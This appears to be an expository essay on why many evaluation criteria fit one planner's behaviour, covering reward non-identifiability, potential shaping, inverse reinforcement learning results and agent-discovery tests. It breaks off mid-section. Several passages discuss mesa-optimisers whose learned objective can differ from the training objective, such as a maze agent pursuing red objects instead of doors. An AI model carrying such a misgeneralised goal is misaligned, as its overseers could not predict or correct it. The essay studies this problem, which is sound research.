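# Which evaluation criterion does a planning system use? The problem of several scores fitting one system

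## What a planner's evaluation criterion is, and why behaviour leaves it open

A planning system, or planner, produces candidate plans or actions, compares them and acts on one. Chess programs, satellite navigation units and people deciding how to spend a Sunday are all planners. A planner's evaluation criterion is the quantity or test its search uses to rank the candidates or accept one.

Several different evaluation criteria usually fit all the evidence so far about a planner (call these compatible criteria), and some of them give different predictions of what it will do next week. Defining the planner's goal as whatever its search scores by therefore tells us very little about what that goal is.

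A shopper is choosing a queue at a supermarket checkout. The open queues are her candidates. Her search procedure, which generates candidates, orders them and determines when to stop, is to look from left to right and stop after the fifth queue. Her evaluation criterion is the number of people in each queue, and she joins the one with the fewest. An onlooker sees only which queue she joins. For all the onlooker can tell, she is counting the items in the trolleys or estimating the waiting time, since all three criteria would usually lead her to the same queue.

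Two more terms describe the shopper from the outside. Her policy is her whole input-output behaviour, the complete rule from situations to actions. Here it specifies which queue she joins for every possible arrangement of queues. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the version common in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on a numerical signal), where a policy maps the history of actions and observations so far to a probability for each next action. A reward function gives a number to each state or action, and one may describe an agent as maximising the total over time. The shopper really does count heads to choose a queue, but a reward function may be only an onlooker's later description that corresponds to nothing inside her.

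### A score that fits anything

For any policy whatever, there is a reward function that the policy maximises. The proof takes three lines.

1. Let π be any policy, and let π(h) be the action it picks after history h.
2. Set U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.
3. A system that follows π collects 1 at every step, and no step can pay more, so π maximises the total.

This score needs a small change when actions affect how long the game lasts. Suppose π ends the game after three steps, for a total of 3. A system that deviates at the third step gets 0 for that step, but if the deviation keeps the game going for ten more steps, the system can go back to following π and finish with 12. Giving no reward after the first deviation fixes this. Leike and colleagues use a score of this general kind, which rewards an agent only while its history belongs to a chosen set, to show that if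 acceptable behaviour is possible at all, some reward function has that behaviour as its optimum.

An even simpler construction gives 0 to everything, which makes every policy optimal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, trace this observation to early work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. They also give examples of silly goals: a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° has the goal of setting the room to 20°, and a rock has the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock.

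So if X can be any score, "it maximises X" rules nothing out and is true of both the shopper and the rock. The 1-or-0 score is also useless for predicting what π does in a new situation, because we would have to know that already to work out the score.

### Looking inside

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, try to avoid the triviality by defining an optimiser in terms of the algorithm it runs. In their definition, a system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Two systems can therefore behave identically even though only one of them is an optimiser.

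A planner that used the 1-or-0 score in its own search would have to contain π to compute the score, and would then have no need to search. To be useful in a search, a criterion must be something the planner can evaluate before it has the answer, like the number of heads in a queue. This requirement rules out the 1-or-0 score, at least for practical purposes, but it doesn't settle whether the planner counts heads or trolley items.

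Hubinger and colleagues also use this definition to distinguish two objectives. They are mostly interested in neural networks that training has turned into optimisers, which they call mesa-optimisers. The mesa-objective is the objective that such a network's search uses. The behavioural objective is the one that the system's behaviour suggests, which they define as what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. A brick has a behavioural objective, which is to behave like a brick, but it has no mesa-objective because it does not search. Even perfect inference would leave a choice between explanations, because many pairings of a reward function with a rule for acting on it give the same policy.

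Hubinger gave a less trivial case when Daniel Filan interviewed him on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021). OpenAI Five played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level, and anyone watching would say that it was trying to win. Hubinger guessed that it consisted mostly of heuristics that training had kept because they win games, with little search and no very coherent internal objective. He also said that researchers could not yet look inside such models and tell whether they were searching.

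A commenter on the paper doubted that the split matters, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom ascribing goals to a system is justified when doing so helps to predict what the system does. A tree behaves as if it were maximising the sunlight on its leaves, and this description predicts well whether or not the tree performs any search. One could defend the split by arguing that the internal objective predicts better in unfamiliar situations, but the commenter disputed this too, using the example of a planner that searches for high returns with a learned model of its surroundings. In a place the model doesn't fit, the planner will search as before, but it will score plans using inaccurate predictions, so knowing its criterion does little to help predict what it will do.

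One of the paper's authors replied, without much confidence, that the internal view at least lets us expect this failure where the evaluation no longer connects properly to the rest of the system. On the behavioural view, it is unclear why the old description worked, and so unclear when it will stop working. That seems a fair answer, but it concedes that a criterion predicts behaviour only in combination with the beliefs it relies on.

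*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) makes Dennett's idea quantitative. It measures how much better one can predict a system's decisions by supposing that the system optimises a given utility function, at whatever level of competence fits best, than by guessing at random. A shopper who faces two queues and joins the shorter one four times in five scores 0.19 for "prefers the shorter queue". One who always joins it scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. The formula makes no reference to search. A shopper who joins the *longer* queue four times in five also scores 0.19 for "prefers the shorter queue", because a policy that reliably does badly on a quantity is as unlikely to be an accident as one that reliably does well. MacDermott and colleagues note this and describe a signed version that would distinguish the two cases.

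### The bottle cap, the liver and the Go player

Another family of definitions is based on a system's effects. On this view, a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or acted randomly. We can call this the absence test. Filan gave two counterexamples to it that people in the field still use.

The first is the cap on a bottle of water. Without the cap the water would evaporate or spill, and with it the water stays put, so by this test the cap is an optimiser of water in the bottle. But a cap is a rigid object that has no alternatives to choose from and evaluates nothing. Any optimising was done earlier, by the person who designed it. Hubinger and colleagues borrowed the example to motivate their own definition. Filan didn't find it overwhelming, since the test could be amended to count a thing as an optimiser only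 if no simpler description of it is available, and the cap has a very simple one, "rigid object of such a shape".

That clause helps less with a liver, which is hard to describe. If a man lost his liver, his bank balance would fall sharply. With the rest of his body held fixed, it is also difficult to think of anything the liver could do to make him much richer. By the absence test, the liver is an excellent optimiser of his bank balance. But it breaks down toxins, makes proteins and helps with digestion, and no part of it registers the balance.

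Several readers suggested ways to fix the test. One argued that the cap and the liver are both products of real optimisers, so the test correctly detects an optimiser in their causal history. Filan answered that, on this reading, the earth's crust would have an optimiser of the number of Holiday Inns in its causal history. Another reader proposed that an optimiser must sense the state of something, have at least two options that affect it, and connect the sensing to the options in a way that tends to raise the quantity. The cap senses nothing, and the liver senses blood but not money. This definition works rather better, but applying it requires examining the mechanism, which the absence test was supposed to avoid.

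In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint instead defines an optimising system as a whole physical arrangement, rather than a part of one, that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations into a small set of target ones, even if disturbed on the way. The capped bottle doesn't qualify, because a water molecule that ends up outside has no tendency to come back. The man together with the economy he earns in does, and Flint thinks that asking whether his liver is the part doing the optimising is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

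These are good answers to Filan's cases, but they don't help much in finding a criterion. Flint counts a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as an optimising system, even though the ball doesn't score any options. He comes much closer to locating a scoring part when he distinguishes systems that a microscopic change can redirect to a new target. For example, flipping one sign in the code of a robot that moves balls to the bottom of the valley will make it take them to the top.

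Filan later gave the opposite kind of counterexample to the absence test in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. In a Frankfurt-style thought experiment about moral responsibility, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does, unaware that a chip in her brain would have forced her to shoot if she had decided against it. She seems responsible even though she could not have done otherwise. In Filan's version, a fairly strong Go player imagines what would follow from various moves and plays the ones that make winning more likely. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he starts to play badly or dies. Removing the player would make his side more likely to win. By the absence test, he therefore can't count as optimising for victory and, if anything, counts as optimising for defeat, although he is plainly searching and evaluating.

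A reader who replied was not sure the case succeeds. If the player ultimately wants his side to win, the reader argued, then not handing over to Shin is a shortcoming in how he pursues that goal, and he can still be called good at a narrower goal, such as winning by himself. The reader recognised that this reasoning could let anyone count as optimising very hard for doing exactly what they do, and suggested admitting only simple goals. But that restriction can pick out the wrong goal when an agent is mistaken. Suppose Alice has spent her life in a room with one button, and people outside have given her every proof that pressing it creates nice paintings, when in fact it destroys them. She likes paintings, so she presses it regularly. Destroying paintings is a simple goal that fits the results, but her criterion applies to the outcomes she predicts, so finding it requires knowing what she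 believes, as it did for the planner with the ill-fitting model.

Filan wanted a definition of optimisation in terms of a program's internal workings, one that would let somebody decide whether a program optimises without running it. In a later review of his bottle cap argument, he wrote that to the best of his knowledge nobody had developed one. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by the right sort of internal features, a search and a represented objective, but these are harder to recognise in a trained network than in a program with helpful comments. They also admit in a footnote that search may turn out to be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective.

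### Which differences matter

Some compatible criteria differ in ways that don't matter. If the shopper counted shoes instead of heads, or added ten to every count, she would rank the queues the same way (assuming two shoes each). Units and zero points are conventional. Changing the sign is also harmless if the search switches between maximising and minimising to match. On AXRP, Filan asked Hubinger about a badly written maze program that finds the shortest path. Its variable "my_utility" holds the length of the path, and its function "my_maximizer" minimises. Hubinger answered that the program's objective is the negative of what "my_utility" holds, regardless of the names.

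Where rewards build up over time, there are less obvious harmless changes. One is potential shaping. Pick any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and whenever the system moves from state s to state s′, add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where γ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole run the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

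and everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), at least when the run is endless, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Every plan from the same starting point gets the same shift, so the ranking of plans doesn't move.

The other change spreads a reward differently over the possible results of an action while keeping its average the same. For example, one criterion might give every bus trip 5 points, while another gives 10 points to a trip on a late bus and 0 to a trip on a punctual one. As long as half the buses run late, both average 5 points, so no choice between bus and train will distinguish them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that these two kinds of change, alone or combined, are exactly the ones that preserve the policy of a "Boltzmann-rational" agent, which picks actions with a probability that rises exponentially with their expected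 value. An agent that always takes a best action permits more changes, because only the set of best actions has to stay the same.

The two criteria in the bus example produce the same behaviour only until the bus company fixes its timetable. Then one traveller carries on as before, and the other loses all interest in buses. Potential shaping avoids this problem because the cancellation doesn't depend on what actions lead to. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes explicit that whether an ambiguity is tolerable depends on the intended use. A difference that leaves the best policy unchanged doesn't matter for computing that policy in the present environment, but it may matter for predicting behaviour after the environment changes.

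A standard example of a substantive difference is a maze that Hubinger and colleagues describe. During training, an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and all the doors happen to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" fit its behaviour equally well. The agent is then moved to mazes with blue doors and red objects. *Utility ≠ Reward*, an essay by one of the co-authors, lists three possible results. The agent might go to the blue doors or go competently to the red objects, and either result would be evidence about its criterion. It might instead twitch and walk into walls, which would show that its abilities didn't carry over but give almost no evidence about its criterion.

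Some rival criterion always remains, however. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask how anyone could distinguish a goal from the same goal with one more condition attached, such as winning a tennis match from winning it within a certain time. They think the problem affects tests on a system's internals as much as tests on its behaviour, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Abel and colleagues similarly argue that an observer has to bring in some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, and that the choice of principle is arbitrary. They present this as a philosophical argument and leave the formal proof for later. Both arguments look strong against the hope of a test that eliminates every rival at once. They are weaker against the smaller aim of comparing two criteria that somebody has written down and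 that predict different conduct in some situation, because one can observe what the system does there.

Investigating a planner's criterion usually means intervening, or deliberately changing one part of the system or its surroundings to see what else changes. An experimenter could put a single customer with a heaped trolley at till three and make sure the shopper notices. This is a world change, because it changes what her actions lead to and she knows about it. One proposed test for agents is whether a system adapts to changes of this kind. If she joins that queue, she is probably counting heads. If she avoids it, she could be counting items or estimating minutes. The experimenter could also have her look from right to left or give up after three queues (a search change), or get her to leave children out of the count while searching exactly as before (a score change). None of these interventions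 would rule out that she is counting shoes rather than heads, so it remains open which interventions, if any, would single out one criterion.

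## A route planner written four ways

A delivery robot has three plans to choose from. Plan A takes 4 steps and delivers a parcel, plan B takes 6 steps and also delivers it, and plan C takes 3 steps and delivers nothing. Four programmers each write software to make the choice.

- Program 1 gives a plan 10 points for a delivery, takes off one point per step and picks the highest score. A gets 6, B gets 4 and C gets −3.
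- Program 2 sorts the plans by length, tries the shortest first and stops at the first one that delivers. It rejects C and accepts A.
- Program 3 looks up the answer in a table, where its programmer has written "A".
- Program 4 works like Program 1, but gives 20 points for a delivery, takes off two per step and adds 7 to every plan. A gets 19, B gets 15 and C gets 1.

All four programs send the robot along plan A. Program 3 compares nothing, so it isn't really a planner, but from the outside it looks like the others. Because we have the code, we can check what somebody who couldn't read it could learn from each kind of intervention.

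If roadworks stretch plan A to 9 steps and all four programs receive the new map, Programs 1 and 4 switch to B, because Program 1 now gives A only 1 point and Program 4 gives it 9. Program 2 rejects C and then reaches B before A, while Program 3 still returns A.

To change the search, we clear the roadworks and make every program consider the longest plan first. Program 2 tries B, finds that it delivers and stops. Programs 1 and 4 score all the plans before choosing, so the order can affect their choice only if two plans tie.

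To test a change in the score, we restore the original order and stop counting deliveries. Program 1 then gives plans A, B and C scores of −4, −6 and −3, and Program 4 gives them −1, −5 and 1, so both pick C. Program 2 now accepts any plan, so it takes the first one it tries, which is also C.

| | As written | A takes 9 steps | Longest first | Deliveries stop counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 (10 per delivery, minus steps) | A | B | A | C |
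| Program 2 (shortest first, stop at a delivery) | A | B | B | C |
| Program 3 (table) | A | A | A | A |
| Program 4 (20 per delivery, minus twice the steps, plus 7) | A | B | A | C |

Program 3 failed the roadworks test only because its table is so short. If each plan could take anything from 1 to 10 steps, a table with 1,000 rows could hold Program 1's answer for every case, and no roadworks within that range would distinguish the two. Changing the score still would, because changing one number redirects Program 1 on all the maps at once, whereas somebody would have to edit the table row by row to get the same effect.

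The roadworks also made Programs 1 and 2 look more alike than they are. Suppose floods lengthen A to 15 steps and B to 16. Program 1 scores A at −5, B at −6 and C at −3, so the robot chooses C, a short walk that delivers nothing. Program 2 still stops only at a plan that delivers, so it picks A. Program 1 will take up to 10 extra steps to make a delivery, while Program 2 has no limit, but a change in the world reveals this difference only if it adds enough steps to the deliveries.

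The score change also requires care in Program 2, where "deliveries stop counting" has to mean that every plan passes the test. If every plan failed instead, Program 2 would have no plans left and the robot wouldn't move. Program 1 can't fail this way, because at least one plan always has the highest score. An experimenter who doesn't know how each program uses the criterion in its search can't be sure of making the same change to both.

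### Twice the score plus seven

Program 4's score is always 7 more than twice Program 1's. The two programs rank the plans identically whatever happens to the roads, so we can't tell from the robot's route which one it is running unless something besides the ranking uses the score.

A threshold would make the programs behave differently. If the robot stays in the depot unless its best plan scores at least 10, Program 1 (best score 6) keeps it there and Program 4 (best score 19) sends it out. To make them agree again, someone would have to convert Program 4's threshold from 10 to 27. An experimenter could also separate them by setting both to the same raw value, say 1.5 points per delivery. Program 1 would still deliver and Program 4 wouldn't. But this is really a different change in each program, since 1.5 points offsets one and a half steps in Program 1 and three quarters of a step in Program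 4.

The scale of the scores also matters when choices are noisy. Suppose each program picks plans at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of the score. Program 1 then picks plan B about 12% of the time, and Program 4 less than 2%. The 7 cancels out, but the doubling makes every gap between scores twice as large. If the noise in Program 4 were also doubled, the two programs would pick plan B equally often. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, describes this trade-off between the scale of a reward and the scale of the noise. An observer who doesn't know how noisy the robot's choices are can't work out the scale of its scores from its mistakes.

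The review adds that constant shifts are harmless only when episode length is fixed. Adding 7 is harmless because each plan gets it once. If Program 1 added an extra 2 points per *step*, it would score A at 14, B at 16 and C at 3, and the robot would take B, the scenic route.

### Does "shortest first" belong to the search or the criterion?

Program 2 tests whether a plan delivers and sorts the plans by length, but it has no overall score. Ordering the candidates is normally the search procedure's job, so the criterion could be just "delivers", and reversing the sort would be a change to the search. But sorting is a kind of ranking, so the criterion could equally be "delivers, and then as short as possible". In that case, reversing the sort also reversed the preference for short plans, which is half of the criterion.

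Whether Program 2 selects for length seems to depend on how its list gets ordered. Suppose someone shuffles the list of plans before the program gets it. If the program sorts the list by length, it will put A back ahead of B and still choose A. Part of it compares lengths, so it's fair to count length as part of what it selects for. A version that relied on the list arriving in the right order would choose whichever of A and B came first. A third version might build its own plans one step at a time, trying every 3-step plan before any 4-step plan. It never compares two lengths, and just finds short plans sooner. I think "search" is the better word for that, though the robot's ordinary deliveries wouldn't distinguish this version from the one that sorts.

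Economists have the same problem when they explain people's choices. In Herbert Simon's 1955 model of satisficing, a person looks through the options one at a time and takes the first that is good enough. In *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice*, Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean (2015) proved that this model fits any pattern of choices if the search order can vary freely from one set of options to the next. Any choice can be explained by assuming that every option was good enough and the person saw the chosen one first.

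To get a testable model, Aguiar and colleagues assume that each option has some chance of coming up first. Choices can then vary only among the options that are good enough, and otherwise must look like ordinary maximising. Program 2 would fit this model well if it used a shuffled list, since it would pick A half the time, B half the time and C never. But so would a program that examined all the plans, scored A and B equally and tossed a coin to choose between them. Aguiar and colleagues point out this second reading themselves.

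We may therefore learn little about people's criterion from their final choices. Caplin and Dean (2011) explain in *Search, choice, and revealed preference* that someone who picks one option over a better one may not have noticed the better one. To address this, they record how a person's provisional choice changes over time.

Caplin, Dean and Martin, in *Search and Satisficing*, tried this with students at New York University. The students chose from sets of 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money, each written out in words as a string of additions and subtractions. They could change their selection at any time, and their payment depended on what they had selected at a random moment they didn't know in advance, so it made sense to keep the best option found so far selected. Most students moved from lower to higher amounts, as they would if they worked out one option at a time, and stopped once they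 had passed a roughly fixed level. This level was higher for larger sets and for harder arithmetic. Some students worked down from the top of the screen and did badly when the good options were at the bottom.

A rival explanation was that the students looked at everything but made arithmetic mistakes. This model fit the data only if the mistakes were very large, and even then it predicted better results in the large, difficult sets than the students achieved. So a record of the process can separate the stopping level from the search order, at least in this setting. The equivalent for the robot would be a log of the plans it considered. Program 2's log would show that it rejected C and never tested B, whereas Program 1 scores all three.

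### Rewards over time

So far each plan has had a single score, but many planners add up a reward for each step. Two criteria can then assign different rewards to every step and still give every complete plan the same total.

The standard case is the potential shaping described earlier, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that it leaves the best policy unchanged. Designers use shaping to help a system learn by rewarding progress, but the obvious ways of doing this can go badly wrong. A robot that gains a point for each step towards the customer's door, but loses none for each step away, can earn points forever by pacing back and forth. Potential shaping prevents this because the robot loses those points when it retreats.

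Over an endless run, these additions cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every plan from the same start. If the run stops after H steps, γᴴΦ(s_H) also remains. This term depends on where the plan finishes and could affect the ranking.

Setting Φ to 0 wherever a run can end removes that term, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* does this. On an endless run, the term shrinks to 0 without this step, provided Φ is bounded. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out that a potential that grows as fast as γᴴ shrinks leaves a nonzero remainder. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that apart from rescaling, no other change to the reward is safe in every environment.

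All this concerns the ranking of complete plans, but some planners don't look that far ahead. Suppose the robot can go left, for a reward of 1 and then 5, or right, for a reward of 2 and then 0, with no discounting (γ = 1). Suppose also that the place on the left has a potential of 4 and everywhere else has a potential of 0.

| | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, original rewards | 1 | 5 | 6 |
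| Left, shaped rewards | 1 + 4 = 5 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 6 |
| Right, under both | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A planner that looks two steps ahead goes left under both the original and the shaped rewards. A planner that looks one step ahead goes right under the original rewards, where it compares 1 with 2, but left under the shaped rewards, where it compares 5 with 2. Whether the two criteria are equivalent therefore depends on how far ahead the planner looks. An experimenter could distinguish them by cutting the planning depth from two steps to one, but not by changing the roads while the planner still looks all the way to the end.

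Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, showed exactly what shaping does to a short-sighted planner. Its effect is the same as using the original rewards and adding a guess about the future at the last state the planner considers, which is how chess programs deal with positions too deep to search. The shaped one-step planner behaves as if it had guessed that going left would bring another 4 later on. (The right guess is 5.)

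This is the "shortest first" problem again. The 4 could be part of the planner's goal or its estimate of what lies beyond its view. We can test this by removing the 5 and making sure the planner has the new information. If the 4 then falls to 0, it was an estimate. If it stays, the robot goes left and gets a true total of 1 instead of 2, and we still don't know whether the 4 is a stale estimate or a built-in bonus.

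Sorg and colleagues also argue that designers should sometimes give a limited planner rewards that differ from their own objective in ways no potential can reproduce. Shaping adds the same total to any two routes that share a start, an end and a number of steps. A general reward can favour one of the routes, which helps when the planner's estimates go wrong partway along. So a designer who knows exactly which criterion the search uses may have chosen it because it produces good results rather than because it defines what a good result is. The method in *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping* (2023) also chooses a reward for its effect on planning, picking one that requires less planning depth from among rewards with the same best policies.

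Learning systems have a related weakness. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) examines a navigation task with shaping rewards computed from a potential Φ, which is based on distance from the goal. At the start Φ is −1, so with γ = 0.99 an agent that bumps into a wall and stays put receives a shaping reward of −0.99 + 1 = 0.01. It would receive more if it were further from the goal. Over a run of up to 324 steps, shaping adds almost the same discounted total whatever the agent does, so it barely changes how policies compare. But the training algorithm uses rewards from single steps and sums over short stretches. The paper predicts that shaping will increase deaths early in training, while the agent still acts nearly at random.

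For some learners, the potential can also be moved from the rewards into the initial value estimates. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that the learner makes the same updates either way.

### Working backwards from noisy choices

An onlooker who can't read the robot's code could watch it long enough to learn the probability of every action in every state. Even if they also knew where each action leads, how much the robot discounts the future and how noisy its choices are, they couldn't work out its rewards.

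Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved this for agents that get a bonus, weighted by a number λ, for keeping their choices random. Such an agent takes good actions more often than bad ones but gives every action some probability. Write π(a|s) for the probability of action a in state s, and T(s′|s, a) for the probability that the action leads to state s′. A value function v gives the total that the agent can expect from each state onwards. Their Theorem 1 is that one can choose *any* function v, and exactly one reward function will make v the value function and π the best policy:

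f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

The formula is mostly a rearrangement. For this kind of agent, λ log π(a|s) equals the value of taking the action minus the value of being in the state. The value of the action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads, and solving for the immediate reward gives f. (The proof then has to check that v really is the value function for that reward.)

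Counting also shows the ambiguity. With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward function consists of 400 numbers. The four probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the policy supplies only three independent numbers per state, or 300 in total. This leaves 100 numbers undetermined, which are the values of the states.

In the left-right choice, let λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. Left is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 and right is worth 2, so the logarithm of the odds of going left is 3.5, and the robot goes left about 33 times for each time it goes right. From this, the onlooker can infer only that the immediate advantage of left plus 0.9 times its later advantage equals 3.5. The true reward for left is 1 less at once and 5 more later, but a reward of 3.5 more at once and nothing extra later would produce the same odds.

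Now let the onlooker watch a second robot, which has the same rewards but is much less patient (γ = 0.1). Its log-odds are −1 + 0.1 × 5 = −0.5, so it goes left only 38% of the time. The two robots give two equations:

immediate + 0.9 × later = 3.5

immediate + 0.1 × later = −0.5

Subtracting one from the other gives 0.8 × later = 4. The later advantage is therefore 5 and the immediate one −1.

Cao and colleagues' general remedy, Theorem 2, applies this idea to all the states and actions at once. Observing two agents with the same rewards but different discount factors, or with different enough dynamics, determines the reward function up to an added constant. "Different enough" is a condition on a set of linear equations, and roughly means that the actions have sufficiently varied effects. In practice the condition has to hold by some margin. If the two robots had discount factors of 0.9 and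 0.85, for example, an error of 0.1 in one of the log-odds would shift the estimate of the later advantage by 2.

This is consistent with the result that shaping survives any change in the dynamics, because Ng and colleagues let the reward depend on the state that the robot actually reaches, so the shaping terms still cancel when the roads change. In Cao and colleagues' version, the reward depends only on the current state and the action. One can average a shaping term over the places an action usually leads to and build it into such a reward, but after the roads change, the average is wrong and the terms no longer cancel.

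Changing the discount factor can reveal either kind. At γ = 0.1, going right is worth 2 under both sets of rewards, while going left is worth 1.5 under the original rewards and 5.1 under the shaped ones. Even a planner that looks all the way ahead will now go right under the original rewards and left under the shaped ones.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that expert behaviour in a single environment determines the rewards for states and actions only up to shaping, however much data one has. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general state and action spaces, where the rewards for situations the agent never encounters are also undetermined.

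### Choosing the next maze

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two reasons why an observer can't identify an agent's reward. Representational unidentifiability occurs in every environment, because multiplying all the rewards by a positive number or adding a constant never changes what the agent does, and a reward that is the same everywhere fits any behaviour. Experimental unidentifiability arises when the environments observed so far don't separate the candidate rewards, so a better experiment might resolve it.

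The difference between Programs 1 and 4 is representational. Amin and Singh standardize rewards by rescaling them so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. If we rescale the programs' scores this way, both programs score A at 1, B at 7/9 and C at 0.

An agent that always takes the shortest path to a square x illustrates experimental unidentifiability. It may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, but less, and pass through y when this adds no steps. Adding walls can make the expected routes differ between these two explanations. In one maze, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which also gives some information about how much more it values x.

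If experimenters could arrange any dynamics, they could remove this kind of ambiguity to any precision. Amin and Singh's procedure first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs of states. For each remaining state, it offers a choice between staying there and a gamble on the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent's choice changes. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

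For the robot, this means offering a choice between plan B for certain and a gamble between A and C. Program 4 and a version of Program 1 that averages its scores both switch to the gamble when the chance of A passes 7/9, or about 78%. The gambles show where B falls between C and A, which a plain ranking doesn't, but not the units of the scores.

Real experimenters have less freedom. Amin and Singh also ran simulations in which they could only put up walls in a 10 × 10 grid, where one square was worth 10 and five others were worth 1. With a single maze, even the best method they tried had an error of more than 5 for some square. Choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible worked well.

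The choice of environment can matter more than the amount of data. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two small grid worlds with the same kinds of squares arranged differently. A reward learned in one layout works in both, but a reward learned in the other can fail when the agent moves to the first.

The observer may not need the exact reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that if the environments' dynamics differ enough (the technical condition is linear independence), the learned reward transfers to a new environment even when the reward isn't fully identified. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), a learner's actions create different environments for the agent it is watching, and the learner tries to learn only the part of that agent's reward that matters for its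 own strategy.

### Good enough for what?

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* generalises this. Each source of evidence sorts the possible reward functions into groups whose members it can't distinguish. The evidence is sufficient for a given use if all the members of each group would give the same result. For a fixed environment and unlimited data, some of the groups are as follows.

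| Evidence | Differences it leaves open |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps exactly the same actions best |
| Probabilities of a noisy agent's actions | Shaping, and moving reward between the outcomes of an action while keeping the average |
| A noisy judge's comparisons of complete runs | Shaping by a potential that is equal in all starting states, and rewards for moves that no run can reach |
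| A noisy judge's comparisons of any stretches of behaviour | Only the rewards for impossible moves |

Comparisons from a judge who sometimes errs can tell us more than error-free comparisons, which give only the order of the runs. If the judge makes more mistakes when two runs are close in value, the error rate shows how large the difference is. For the robot, the order A, B, C doesn't tell us when to prefer a gamble between A and C to a certain B, so error-free comparisons may not be enough to find the best policy when outcomes are random. To use the error rate this way, we need to know how the judge's errors arise and have enough data to measure them.

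Most of the other kinds of evidence are enough to find the best policy in the environment they came from, but predicting behaviour after that environment changes is much harder. The traveller from earlier gets 10 points for a late bus and 0 for a punctual one. While half the buses run late, 1,000 points for a late bus and −990 for a punctual one would fit the same choices, because both average 5. Once all the buses run on time, a bus trip could have any value and still be compatible with those earlier choices. The paper proves more generally that, when rewards can depend on where an action leads, one can choose any expected rewards for the actions wherever the dynamics change and find a compatible reward function that produces them.

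These results also assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its rewards into choices. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods for inferring rewards implicitly assume the agent is short-sighted. Such a method would see the patient robot choose left over right at odds of 33 to 1 and estimate that the first-step reward for left is 3.5 higher, when it is actually 1 lower. An observer might correct this error by looking up the robot's planning depth, but can't do that for an agent whose rationality is unknown.

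## A mouse choosing between two squares

A mouse stands in the middle of three squares in a row. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. A piece of cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to introduce a test for what a system is trying to achieve.

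The mouse can get the cheese by reaching the square it chose and finding the cheese there, or by slipping and finding it in the other square:

heading right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

heading left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

A mouse that wants cheese should head right. If the probability of cheese on the right falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the results of the two moves swap and it should head left. It should also head left if only the ice gets worse, because a mouse that slips three times in four has to aim left to usually end up on the right. If both change at once, it should head right again.

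A single trip to the right doesn't show that the mouse wants cheese, because it may like the right-hand square or turn right out of habit. Kenton and colleagues therefore define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The roadworks in the route planner's town also changed the effects of actions, but Kenton and colleagues add a procedure for identifying which variable the system optimizes.

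### Finding the objective

The model of the mouse has three ordinary variables: the direction it chooses, the square it ends up in and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a *mechanism variable* that specifies how it is determined. For the direction, this is the mouse's decision rule. For the final square, it is the chance of slipping, and for getting the cheese, it is the chance that the cheese is on the right.

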